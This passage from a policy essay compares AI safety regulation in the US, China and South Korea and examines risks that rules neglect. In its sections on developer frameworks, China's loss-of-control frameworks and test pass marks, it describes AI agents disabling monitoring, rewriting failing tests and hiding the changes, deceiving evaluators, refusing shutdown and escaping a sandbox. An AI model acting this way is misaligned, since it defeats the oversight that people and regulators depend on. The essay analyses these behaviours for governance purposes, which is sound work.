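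Like standards that let companies set their own minimums, this can put a careful developer at a disadvantage. Suppose one company's framework promises to stop if its coding agent disables its monitoring in more than 1 run in 1,000, while another's promises only to "take such behaviour into account". If both measure a rate of 5 in 1,000 and don't stop, the first could owe $1 million, while the second has probably complied. A lawyer advising a third company would therefore recommend the vaguer promise. New York's requirement for detail should limit vague promises, but a company could still promise precisely to tolerate a rate of 10 in 1,000.

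A developer can also replace a strict promise with a weaker one. Anthropic did this in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy sets out how Anthropic's safeguards will keep up with its models' abilities. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

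SB 53 was already in force, but it allows a developer to change its safety pledges. The law binds a developer only to the framework it publishes to comply with the law, so a pledge that appears only in a separate voluntary policy gets little protection. If the pledge is in the legal framework, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. No official has to approve the change, and SB 53 doesn't specify what counts as a good justification. An Illinois auditor would check compliance with the new version. The state could still penalise a breach of the old version that happened before the change, or a false statement about which version applied.

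The revised pledge would also be harder to enforce. A court would have to decide whether Anthropic's lead was "significant", which depends partly on its competitors' unreleased models.

A reasonable argument for the revision is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful competitor overtake it, in which case the pause would make nobody safer. But this is also an argument against relying on frameworks that developers write for themselves, because only a rule that applies to all the leading developers can remove the disadvantage of stopping first.

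Defenders of these laws can reply that disclosure is meant to be a first step. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency to build the evidence for later regulation. Anyone can read the frameworks of the two companies with coding agents and see that only one has a limit. Customers can ask the other company why it has none, and legislators can use the stricter company's limit as a model for a general rule. The change to Anthropic's policy partly supports this reply, since journalists noticed the weaker pledge the same month and could compare it with the old one.

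The laws also change what happens when a company doesn't follow its own safety framework. A developer that ignores a purely voluntary policy mainly risks embarrassment. Under SB 53, an attorney general can sue a developer for failing to carry out a test or provide a safeguard it promised in its framework, without having to prove that its model is dangerous. A judge can decide whether the developer kept that promise more easily than whether a level of robustness was "appropriate".

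Public comparison and legal enforcement both depend on what the frameworks contain. Outsiders can't easily compare frameworks if one company measures how often an agent disables its monitoring and another describes its "culture of safety". Companies may also redact details to protect trade secrets or security. Courts can't enforce limits that the frameworks don't include. These laws therefore work best when a company secretly falls short of ambitious commitments, and they do little about a company that openly commits to very little.

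States could fix part of this without writing technical standards. They could require every framework to state a measurable limit for a few agreed behaviours, such as circumventing oversight, and require developers to give public notice before weakening a limit. Developers would still choose the limits, but outsiders could object before a weaker one took effect.

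## Chinese and South Korean rules

China has set numerical pass marks, which European standards still lack, but the marks are for tests of whether a chatbot's answers contain unlawful or harmful material. Its documents on loss of control are detailed but mostly not binding. South Korean law sets safety duties for the largest models, but the fines are low and the government has promised not to impose them at first.

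### Binding rules on generative AI in China

Seven Chinese government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, and they took effect that August. Providers must not generate content that Chinese law prohibits, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. If they discover such content, they must stop generating it, correct the model (for example, through further training), and report it to the authorities. Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment, and their providers must file details of their algorithms with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

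The Interim Measures don't apply to organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they probably wouldn't cover an agent that escaped during an internal test.

The numerical tests are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Its catalogue entry, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), classes it as a recommended standard, so a provider doesn't break the law merely by departing from it. But the standard is meant to support the filing and testing of services, and a provider that fails its tests could have trouble satisfying the regulator.

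### The pass marks in GB/T 45654-2025

The standard lists 31 types of risk in training data and generated content. Eight fall under "socialist core values", including harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and most of the others concern business violations and people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical information.

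| What is tested | Minimum size of the test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90 per cent of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | It refuses at least 95 per cent |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | It refuses at most 5 per cent |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96 per cent acceptable |
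| Training data, checked by software | 10 per cent of the data of each type | 98 per cent acceptable |

Only the 90 per cent mark is in the main requirements. The other marks in the table and all the sample sizes are in an appendix of reference methods. The main text also bars providers from using a data source if more than 5 per cent of its content is unlawful or harmful.

The pass mark is 90 per cent, so a model can pass with 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions. Ordinary users should get bad answers less often, because the test questions deal with risky subjects. The standard defines model-generated content as what the model produces before any further processing, so a provider can't pass by adding a filter that deletes bad answers, although it may use one as well.

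The two refusal tests prevent a model from passing by refusing every question. Such a model would score 100 per cent on the first test but fail the third, whose questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender and health.

But a model can score well overall while failing completely on one type of risk. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 about promoting terrorism or extremism. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them, so a model that failed all of these but answered everything else well would score about 97.5 per cent. The refusal test might not detect this either. It needs only 20 questions on the subject in a bank of 500, and a model that answered all 20 but refused the rest would have a refusal rate of 96 per cent. Requiring a minimum score for each type of risk would fix this.

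Providers also build their own question banks, so two services that both score 93 per cent may have faced questions of very different difficulty. Regulators and outside testers can use the same methods with their own questions, which would make the results easier to compare.

CSET, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies release new models quickly. The standard recommends updating the question banks every month, but a company rushing to release a model might prefer to keep questions it knows the model can pass.

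### Technical problems without a pass mark

The same standard covers several technical safety problems, but assessors judge compliance mostly from documents. Providers must regularly inspect their models for *backdoors*, hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, as in the face-recognition lock. They must also monitor what users type for malicious attacks. The assessor looks for a plan, records and logs. The standard doesn't require anyone to test how well the inspections work, for example by planting ten backdoors in a model and counting how many the provider finds.

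The standard comes closest to addressing misalignment where it requires providers to improve how well answers respond to "the intent of users' input". A provider passes the corresponding check if its technical plans include measures for this, even if the measures do not work.

A coding agent that rewrites failing tests so that they pass could score close to 100 per cent on the standard's content tests, because its code would contain no extremism, discrimination or trade secrets. An assessor would notice the cheating only by checking the test files, which the standard doesn't require.

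### Loss of control in the Safety Governance Frameworks

China's fullest discussion of loss of control over AI is in a series of non-binding documents from TC260, the standards committee behind GB/T 45654-2025. TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes the framework's warning that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power, with the risk of "vying with humanity for control".

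*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework pairs specific risks with technical countermeasures. For loss of control, the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and an appendix recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages. These measures resemble the stop function in the EU AI Act and, like it, are less effective if a model has learned to avoid being stopped. Companies are not required to adopt them.

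TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) followed on 14 September. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies helped write it under the CAC's guidance. The framework's preface describes AI as already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and calls for vigilance about whether its speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. Version 2.0 had presented sudden leaps in AI's abilities as a future possibility.

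Version 3.0 also has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. A South Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, compares the approach to personnel management. Each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves its high-risk actions, and the operator withdraws its credentials when it is retired. Few official documents describe misaligned behaviour as concretely as the framework, which, according to the same commentary, discusses real cases in which models deceived evaluators and refused to shut down.

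Chinese companies have made voluntary promises too. An industry safety pledge gained a commitment on frontier AI risks in July 2025, according to 汪 (2025), *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*.

### Newer rules for agents

In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on agents that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. It requires developers to improve their ability to discover, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, which draws on Reuters reporting. Under the policy, users should also keep the final say over agents' decisions. However, a duty to "improve" is easy to meet, since raising the share of improper actions blocked from 10 per cent to 12 per cent in a year would be enough.

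China may adopt a stronger rule. In July 2026 its standards authority approved a plan for a mandatory national standard on the safety of agent applications, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from the Chinese research centre 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心. The planning agency also said it would speed up work on a general AI law. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety and governance research group, told Reuters that the agent standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

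Chinese developers already need such a standard. In 2026 researchers reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so a rule that relied on its developer to monitor and block its actions wouldn't work for copies that other people run.

### How seriously China treats loss of control

Analysts disagree about how much the frameworks' warnings matter. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called version 2.0 a "major leap" towards keeping technology under human control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, thinks it made existential risks a policy consideration. Wang's commentary appeared on the CAC's website, so it is better evidence of what the regulator wanted to emphasize than of what the regulator will enforce.

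Sheehan and Singer are more cautious. They point out that China has so far made binding AI rules mainly to control political content, and that it gives development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice. But they think that version 2.0 was aimed mainly at Chinese agencies and companies, and they expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. TC260 published a draft plan of standards only four months after version 1.0.

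China may also use the frameworks in diplomacy. A Foreign Ministry spokesman cited version 3.0 the day after its release, when journalists asked him about warnings from American AI researchers (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026)).

Part of the disagreement is about what "control" means. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established Chinese definition of AI loss of control, whereas the EU's Code of Practice defines it. OhmyNews argues that for China the danger is technology escaping the order of the state and society. The examples it cites from version 3.0 include "cognitive warfare" and foreign export controls, which have little to do with a model resisting shutdown.

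The plan for a mandatory agent standard is the best evidence so far that China is serious about this problem, because guidance alone commits the government to little. The content of the standard will be stronger evidence. If it requires developers to measure how often agents exceed their permissions and to keep that rate below a limit, China will have gone further on this problem than the EU. A standard that requires only policies and logs would mostly support the sceptics.

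### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) describes the country as combining development policy with a comprehensive AI statute. Like the EU AI Act, the law has one set of duties for very large models and another for sensitive uses.

The Act's duties for large models can apply only to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The enforcement decree sets this threshold, which is roughly the same as California's. Under Article 32, companies must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life cycle, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

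The wording is broader than California's because it isn't limited to catastrophes. If a model's tendency to exceed its instructions made it dangerous, the developer's assessment would almost certainly have to cover it. But the article doesn't mention misalignment, and it doesn't specify how to test for a risk or how much of it may remain.

The phrase "throughout the life cycle" in South Korea's AI Basic Act could cover training and internal testing, where the reach of the EU's rules is disputed. However, the Act defines an AI developer as someone who develops and provides AI, so a company that kept a model entirely to itself could argue that the duties don't apply.

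The other set of duties covers *high-impact AI* in ten areas, including healthcare, nuclear power, hiring, loans and education, so a CV sorter could fall under the Act. Under Article 34, companies must plan how to manage risks, explain results as far as technically feasible, protect users, have people supervise the system, and keep records. The Act sets no minimum for how many errors supervisors must catch, so a recruiter who missed 60 of a sorter's 100 errors might still count as supervising it.

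Companies can ask the ministry whether a system is high-impact. OhmyNews reports only about ten such requests so far. There may be few requests because the categories are clear, or because companies decide for themselves that they are exempt rather than ask. The ministry plans to revise its guidelines by January 2027.

OhmyNews criticises the Act for regulating where AI is used rather than what it does. The criticism is fair for most agents, but it overlooks the Act's duties for large models. South Korea has no national scheme for agents' identities and permissions, although its AI Safety Institute has been preparing principles with Singapore for managing agents' risks.

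South Korea's enforcement is weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry can't fine a company for a poor risk assessment unless it first orders the company to stop or correct the violation and the company ignores the order. The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines, so companies are unlikely to face any before 2027. Until then, compliance will depend mainly on the ministry's orders and companies' concern for their reputations.

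### Exact tests and binding duties

Prabhakar and colleagues warn that voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than a binding law and still carry no penalty. The Chinese and South Korean rules illustrate this. China's Framework 3.0 comes closest to describing the problem of a very capable coding agent that alters its tests and hides the changes from its users, but companies are free to ignore it. South Korea's Act may oblige the developer to assess and reduce the risk, but lets the developer choose the method. China's content standard sets an exact pass mark, but this agent would meet it.

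Like the EU's ban on AI-generated sexual images, the content standard covers harms that people can recognise in the output, so officials can count bad answers and set a limit. To count how often an agent deceives its users, a tester has to create situations that could prompt deception and then check what the agent actually did. Political priorities also played a part, because China built its content tests for a problem its government had wanted to control long before chatbots existed.

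### The five questions applied to China and South Korea

| Question | China: unlawful or harmful output | China: loss of control and agents | South Korea: largest models | South Korea: high-impact AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it named? | Yes, as 31 types of risk | Yes, in the frameworks and the 2026 agent policy | No, only risks in general | Human oversight is; the other technical problems aren't |
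| Must someone assess it? | Yes, for services that can shape public opinion | Mostly recommended, though agent developers must improve at discovering improper behaviour | Yes, throughout the life cycle | Yes, as part of risk management, but not how many errors supervisors catch |
| Must someone reduce it? | Yes, by stopping the output and correcting the model | For agents, developers must improve their ability to block it; otherwise only recommended | Yes, but no level is set | Yes, through supervision and risk management, but no level is set |
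| Is there a test with a pass mark? | Yes, 90 per cent, in a recommended standard | No, though a mandatory agent standard is planned | No | No |
| Can an authority enforce it? | Yes, under the Interim Measures | Not the frameworks; the planned standard would be mandatory | Yes, by an order and then a small fine, after the grace period | The same |

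## Problems that few or no rules address

In the largest count of what AI rules cover, researchers at MIT and at CSET, the Georgetown policy centre, used a language model to sort about 1,000 governance documents by the risks they mention. They found many references to security and robustness, few to AI systems that pursue goals of their own, and almost none to groups of AI agents. The count doesn't show how often rules address side effects or unsafe exploration, two problems on the 2016 list, because it has no category for either.

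### Counting risks in about 1,000 documents

In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) tried the method on more than 950 documents from AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, standards and policies. According to CSET, the team first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. CSET's April 2026 update, with the same title, covers more than 1,000 documents.

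The model scored each document from 1 to 3 for each of 24 types of risk:

- 1 if the document doesn't mention the risk;
- 2 if it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences, without specific measures;
- 3 if it describes comprehensive measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more.

The most covered types of risk included security weaknesses, lack of robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. Multi-agent risks were among the least covered. "Governance failure" was also among the most covered, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the language model applied this category incorrectly.

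*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for the 684 U.S. federal documents in the collection whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

| Type of risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 (38%) | 71 |
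| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 163 (24%) | 72 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 (1%) | 1 |

The category "AI pursuing its own goals" includes reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation and misalignment in general. Only ten federal documents in six years described detailed measures against any of them.

### How far to trust the count

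Most of the documents in the full collection are American and federal, so we can learn little from the count about Europe or Asia. Many never became law. Of the documents, including bills, that the MIT AI Risk Initiative classified as binding law, legislators had enacted only 43 per cent, and 46 per cent were defunct. The archive also leaves out most general laws, such as those on product safety, even where they apply to AI. A short bill on a minor subject counts as much as a major presidential order.

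The language model makes mistakes too. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that it tends to overrate documents that use governance language. Six documents are also a small sample for checking a method, and a systematic validation was still under way after the update. In a related project, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) found that language models sometimes invented, merged or omitted safety measures when extracting them from documents. People therefore did the extraction, which was harder than giving a score from 1 to 3.

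False mentions distort the figures for rare risks most. If the model wrongly found "AI pursuing its own goals" in 2 per cent of the documents that don't mention it, about 13 of the 38 mentions would be false. An error rate just over 1 per cent could account for all nine mentions of multi-agent risks. The model may also have missed some real mentions. With about 30 more, multi-agent risks would have more mentions than "AI pursuing its own goals", but either category would need over 200 more to match robustness.

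Even a correct score doesn't show whether a text imposes a duty. A bill that failed in committee can score 3 for a detailed section on misalignment, while South Korea's binding duty to assess and mitigate risks would presumably score 1 because it doesn't mention misalignment. Nor does a score show whether a rule has a pass mark or whether an authority can enforce it. By contrast, *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a comparison of 21 laws, declarations and company policies, reserves its top score for provisions backed by audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body.

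Hung and colleagues say that when a document names a risk but sets no criteria for assessing it, companies may struggle to work out what compliance means, or may shift responsibility to one another.

### Interactions among many agents

Agents can cause problems together even if each one works as intended. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work and there are 100 vacancies. Each person applies for five jobs, so each vacancy gets about 50 applications. Then everyone gets an agent that applies for all 100 jobs, and each vacancy gets 1,000 applications. On average, applicants are no more likely to get a job than before, and employers need stricter automatic filters to cope. An inspector who examined any one of these agents would miss the problem, because each agent does what its user wants.

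Agents can also cooperate in ways that harm other people. Two shops' pricing agents, each trained to maximise profit, might learn that both shops earn more if neither cuts its prices. Competition law may apply, but it usually requires some agreement or coordination between companies, which is hard to prove if the agents learned the strategy separately.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts such cases by who governs the agents. If one organisation runs them all, it can change or stop the whole group. If several organisations share a platform, they can agree on rules, but each controls only its own agents. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, and failures can spread through whole populations. The agents on the German wiki apparently all belonged to OpenAI, which could have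 stopped them if it had noticed them in time.

The closest rule is in the EU's Code of Practice, which lists "colluding" and mis-coordination with other AI systems among the propensities that signatories must consider. But the Code doesn't expressly require anyone to test a model alongside other companies' agents. A developer could run 100 copies of its own model together and learn little about how they would behave with a competitor's agents. The high-risk rules cover the filter an employer uses to screen job applications, but probably not the applicants' agents that led the employer to need one.

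Reid and colleagues identify missing methods for evaluating agents in groups and standards for agents' identity. Identity standards would be useful even without a new safety duty. If 50,000 automated applications arrived overnight, the standards would at least let an authority find out whose agents had sent them.

### Harmful side effects

A *side effect* is a change a system makes to its surroundings that its task doesn't call for. It usually comes from a misspecified goal that leaves out something people care about.

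Suppose a company rewards a recruitment agent for each interview it books. Once the managers' free time runs out, the agent starts deleting their other meetings. Developers could subtract a penalty λ for each calendar entry it changes:

score = interviews booked − λ × entries changed

An interview in a free slot changes one entry, so it adds 1 − λ to the score. An interview that replaces a meeting changes two entries, so it adds 1 − 2λ. If λ is 0.4, replacing a meeting still adds 0.2, so the agent keeps deleting meetings. If λ is above 1, it books nothing. The agent uses the free slots and leaves the meetings alone only if λ is between 0.5 and 1.

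That range depends on what the developers count as a change. If they include the two confirmation emails for each interview, λ has to be between 0.25 and 0.33. The formula also gives a cancelled lunch the same weight as a cancelled medical appointment.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues discussed another approach, penalising an agent for how much influence it could have. One measure of influence is how much information the agent's actions can pass to its surroundings. They pointed out that a button that cuts off power to a million homes has only two positions, so by this measure it gives the agent just one bit of influence. Researchers have since proposed better measures but have tested them mostly in small simulated worlds.

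The closest rule in the AI Act is the risk management duty in Article 9. It would apply if an AI agent, as a side effect of its task, cancelled meetings that protect workers' safety, but probably not if it only wasted managers' time. The Act's rules for the most capable models would apply only if the side effect contributed to a systemic risk. Neither set of rules expressly requires a provider to measure what its system changes beyond its task.

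Some measurements would be easy. A tester could count deleted meetings by comparing the calendar before and after a run. A rule could also require an agent to get permission before it does anything irreversible. China's latest safety framework recommends human approval for agents' high-risk actions, but companies don't have to follow it.

### Unsafe exploration

A system that learns by trial and error sometimes has to try an action without knowing the result. This is called *exploration*, and it is unsafe when a single bad attempt can do serious damage. In the 2016 paper's example, a cleaning robot may experiment with ways of mopping but should never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.

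Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and picks 1 per cent of them at random to see what happens. If one possible action in 50 is harmful, it will do about two harmful things a day. Its developers could cut the random share to 0.1 per cent, which would reduce this to about one every five days. But the agent would then need ten times as long to gather the same experience, so the total harm would be about the same. To reduce the total, developers have to either limit which actions the agent may try or let it practise in a simulation, which helps only if the simulation includes the dangers of the real world.

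In hiring, such experiments would harm applicants. An AI recruitment agent might reject everyone with a foreign degree for a week to find out whether the remaining candidates do better.

The AI Act regulates real-world testing before a system goes on sale more strictly than it regulates learning afterwards. Under Article 60, a provider generally needs an approved plan and the participants' informed consent to test a system intended for one of the Act's listed sensitive uses in real-world conditions. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Once the system is on the market, Article 43 allows it to keep learning without a new compliance check, provided that the provider planned and documented the changes beforehand.

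The general duties still apply after sale, so a provider should foresee that the agent might discriminate while experimenting. Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning to control feedback loops, but only those involving biased outputs. No article limits how much a system may experiment on the people it affects, or requires the provider to report how many harmful attempts the system made while learning.

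### Interpretability

*Interpretability* is the study of how a model turns an input into an output. It could help with several other problems. If researchers could identify a model's goal from its internal calculations, for example, they could look for goal misgeneralisation before the model misbehaves. They can already connect some parts of large models with particular concepts, but they can't fully explain how such a model reaches a decision.

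The American count puts interpretability in the same category as transparency in general, so it may overstate how well rules cover interpretability. Of the 163 documents that mention this category, 72 describe detailed measures, but a law may make a company publish documents about its model even if nobody at the company understands how the model works.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe a system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable".

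An explanation can be easy to interpret and still be wrong. Suppose a CV sorter rejects 100 applicants with career breaks and gives "too little experience" as the reason each time. If testers add five years of experience to every CV, the sorter accepts 30. If they instead remove only the career breaks, it accepts 65. The stated reason was at best a small part of the truth, and a recruiter who trusted it could overlook possible discrimination against parents.

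An authority could argue that nobody can correctly "interpret" an output using a misleading explanation. The provider could reply that the article requires transparency about the system's operation but doesn't expressly require every explanation to match the model's calculations. The authority's reading fits the article's purpose better, but the article has no test for whether an explanation is accurate enough. Article 86 gives rejected applicants the right to have the employer explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the employer may know only what the sorter displayed.

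For general-purpose models, the Code of Practice mentions a lack of explainability as a possible source of systemic risk, but it doesn't set a minimum level of explainability. A strict minimum would probably keep all of today's most capable models off the market, because nobody can fully explain any of them.

### The five questions applied to the neglected problems

| Question | Interactions among agents | Side effects | Unsafe exploration | Interpretability |
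|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it named? | Yes, in the Code | No | No, although the Act mentions systems that keep learning | Partly, in Article 13 and the Code |
| Must someone assess it? | Signatories must consider it, but not test models from different companies together | Only where it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, or could lead to systemic risk | Under the same conditions; real-world trials before sale also need a plan | Not expressly for the accuracy of explanations |
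| Must someone reduce it? | Only as far as systemic risk requires | Only as far as those risks require | Only as far as those risks require, apart from the safeguards for trials | For high-risk systems, enough for deployers to interpret the output |
| Is there a test with a pass mark? | No | No | No | No |
| Can an authority enforce it? | Through Article 55, against one provider at a time | From December 2027 or August 2028 for high-risk systems; since August 2026 for systemic risks | From the same dates | From December 2027 or August 2028 for Article 13 |

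### Why rules neglect these problems

Immature science explains the row without pass marks, but it doesn't fully explain why rules leave problems out. Researchers haven't solved robustness either, yet 261 federal documents mention it, so legislators are evidently willing to name unsolved problems.

A better explanation for the missing names is that some problems don't resemble anything the law already regulates. Hung and colleagues found that risks that fit established categories, such as privacy and security, tend to get more attention. Coverage is thin where harm is indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible. Multi-agent failures fit that description closely. Product law starts with a product and its maker, but the flood of job applications has no single maker. Side effects also fit the law poorly, because the Act judges a high-risk system largely by its intended purpose,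 and side effects fall outside that purpose.

Political attention probably matters more for misalignment. Federal documents mention dangerous capabilities about three times as often as AI pursuing its own goals. It is easier to explain to voters that a criminal could use AI to build a weapon than that a model could learn the wrong goal. Political attention may already be changing, because the public learned after the count ended in January 2026 that models had broken out of their tests. New laws could still take a long time. Hung and colleagues found that several enacted measures had taken more than a year to pass, including a flood research measure touching on AI that took 664 days.

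Some of these omissions may be deliberate. Writing today's best measure of side effects into law could force companies to use a bad measure for years. Hung and colleagues accept that brief treatment may reflect a preference for flexibility, but it may also be symbolic, and a text's length doesn't show which. The wish to stay flexible is a good reason to leave out a formula for λ, but a weaker reason not to ask companies to record what their agents delete.

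### Whether general duties fill the gaps

Defenders of the existing rules can again argue that broad duties cover problems the law doesn't name. Article 9 covers any reasonably foreseeable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the law firm BCLP describes the Code's list of systemic risks as non-exhaustive. A developer therefore can't ignore a serious side effect just because the text doesn't use that phrase.

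This reply is strongest once a problem is known. After one recruitment agent has deleted a safety meeting, every provider of similar agents can foresee that theirs might do the same. An authority could then enforce the general duty without waiting for a new law.

It is weaker before the first accident, when a provider has to decide where to look. In its comments on the Code's first draft, the digital rights group CDT (2024) said that providers were most likely to prioritise the risks the draft highlighted. CDT wanted more emphasis on discrimination and other well-documented harms to rights, and thought the draft gave too much space to catastrophic risks with little evidence behind them. Its point about priorities also applies to side effects. If a company has ten evaluators and four named risks, it will probably assign few evaluators to a problem that the Code doesn't mention.

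The general duties also leave out many products. An ordinary office agent may fall under neither Article 9 nor the Code's safety chapter, which applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Even where the duties apply, each provider assesses its own product. The makers of the job-application agents could each honestly conclude that their agent is harmless, and employers would still receive 1,000 applications for every vacancy.
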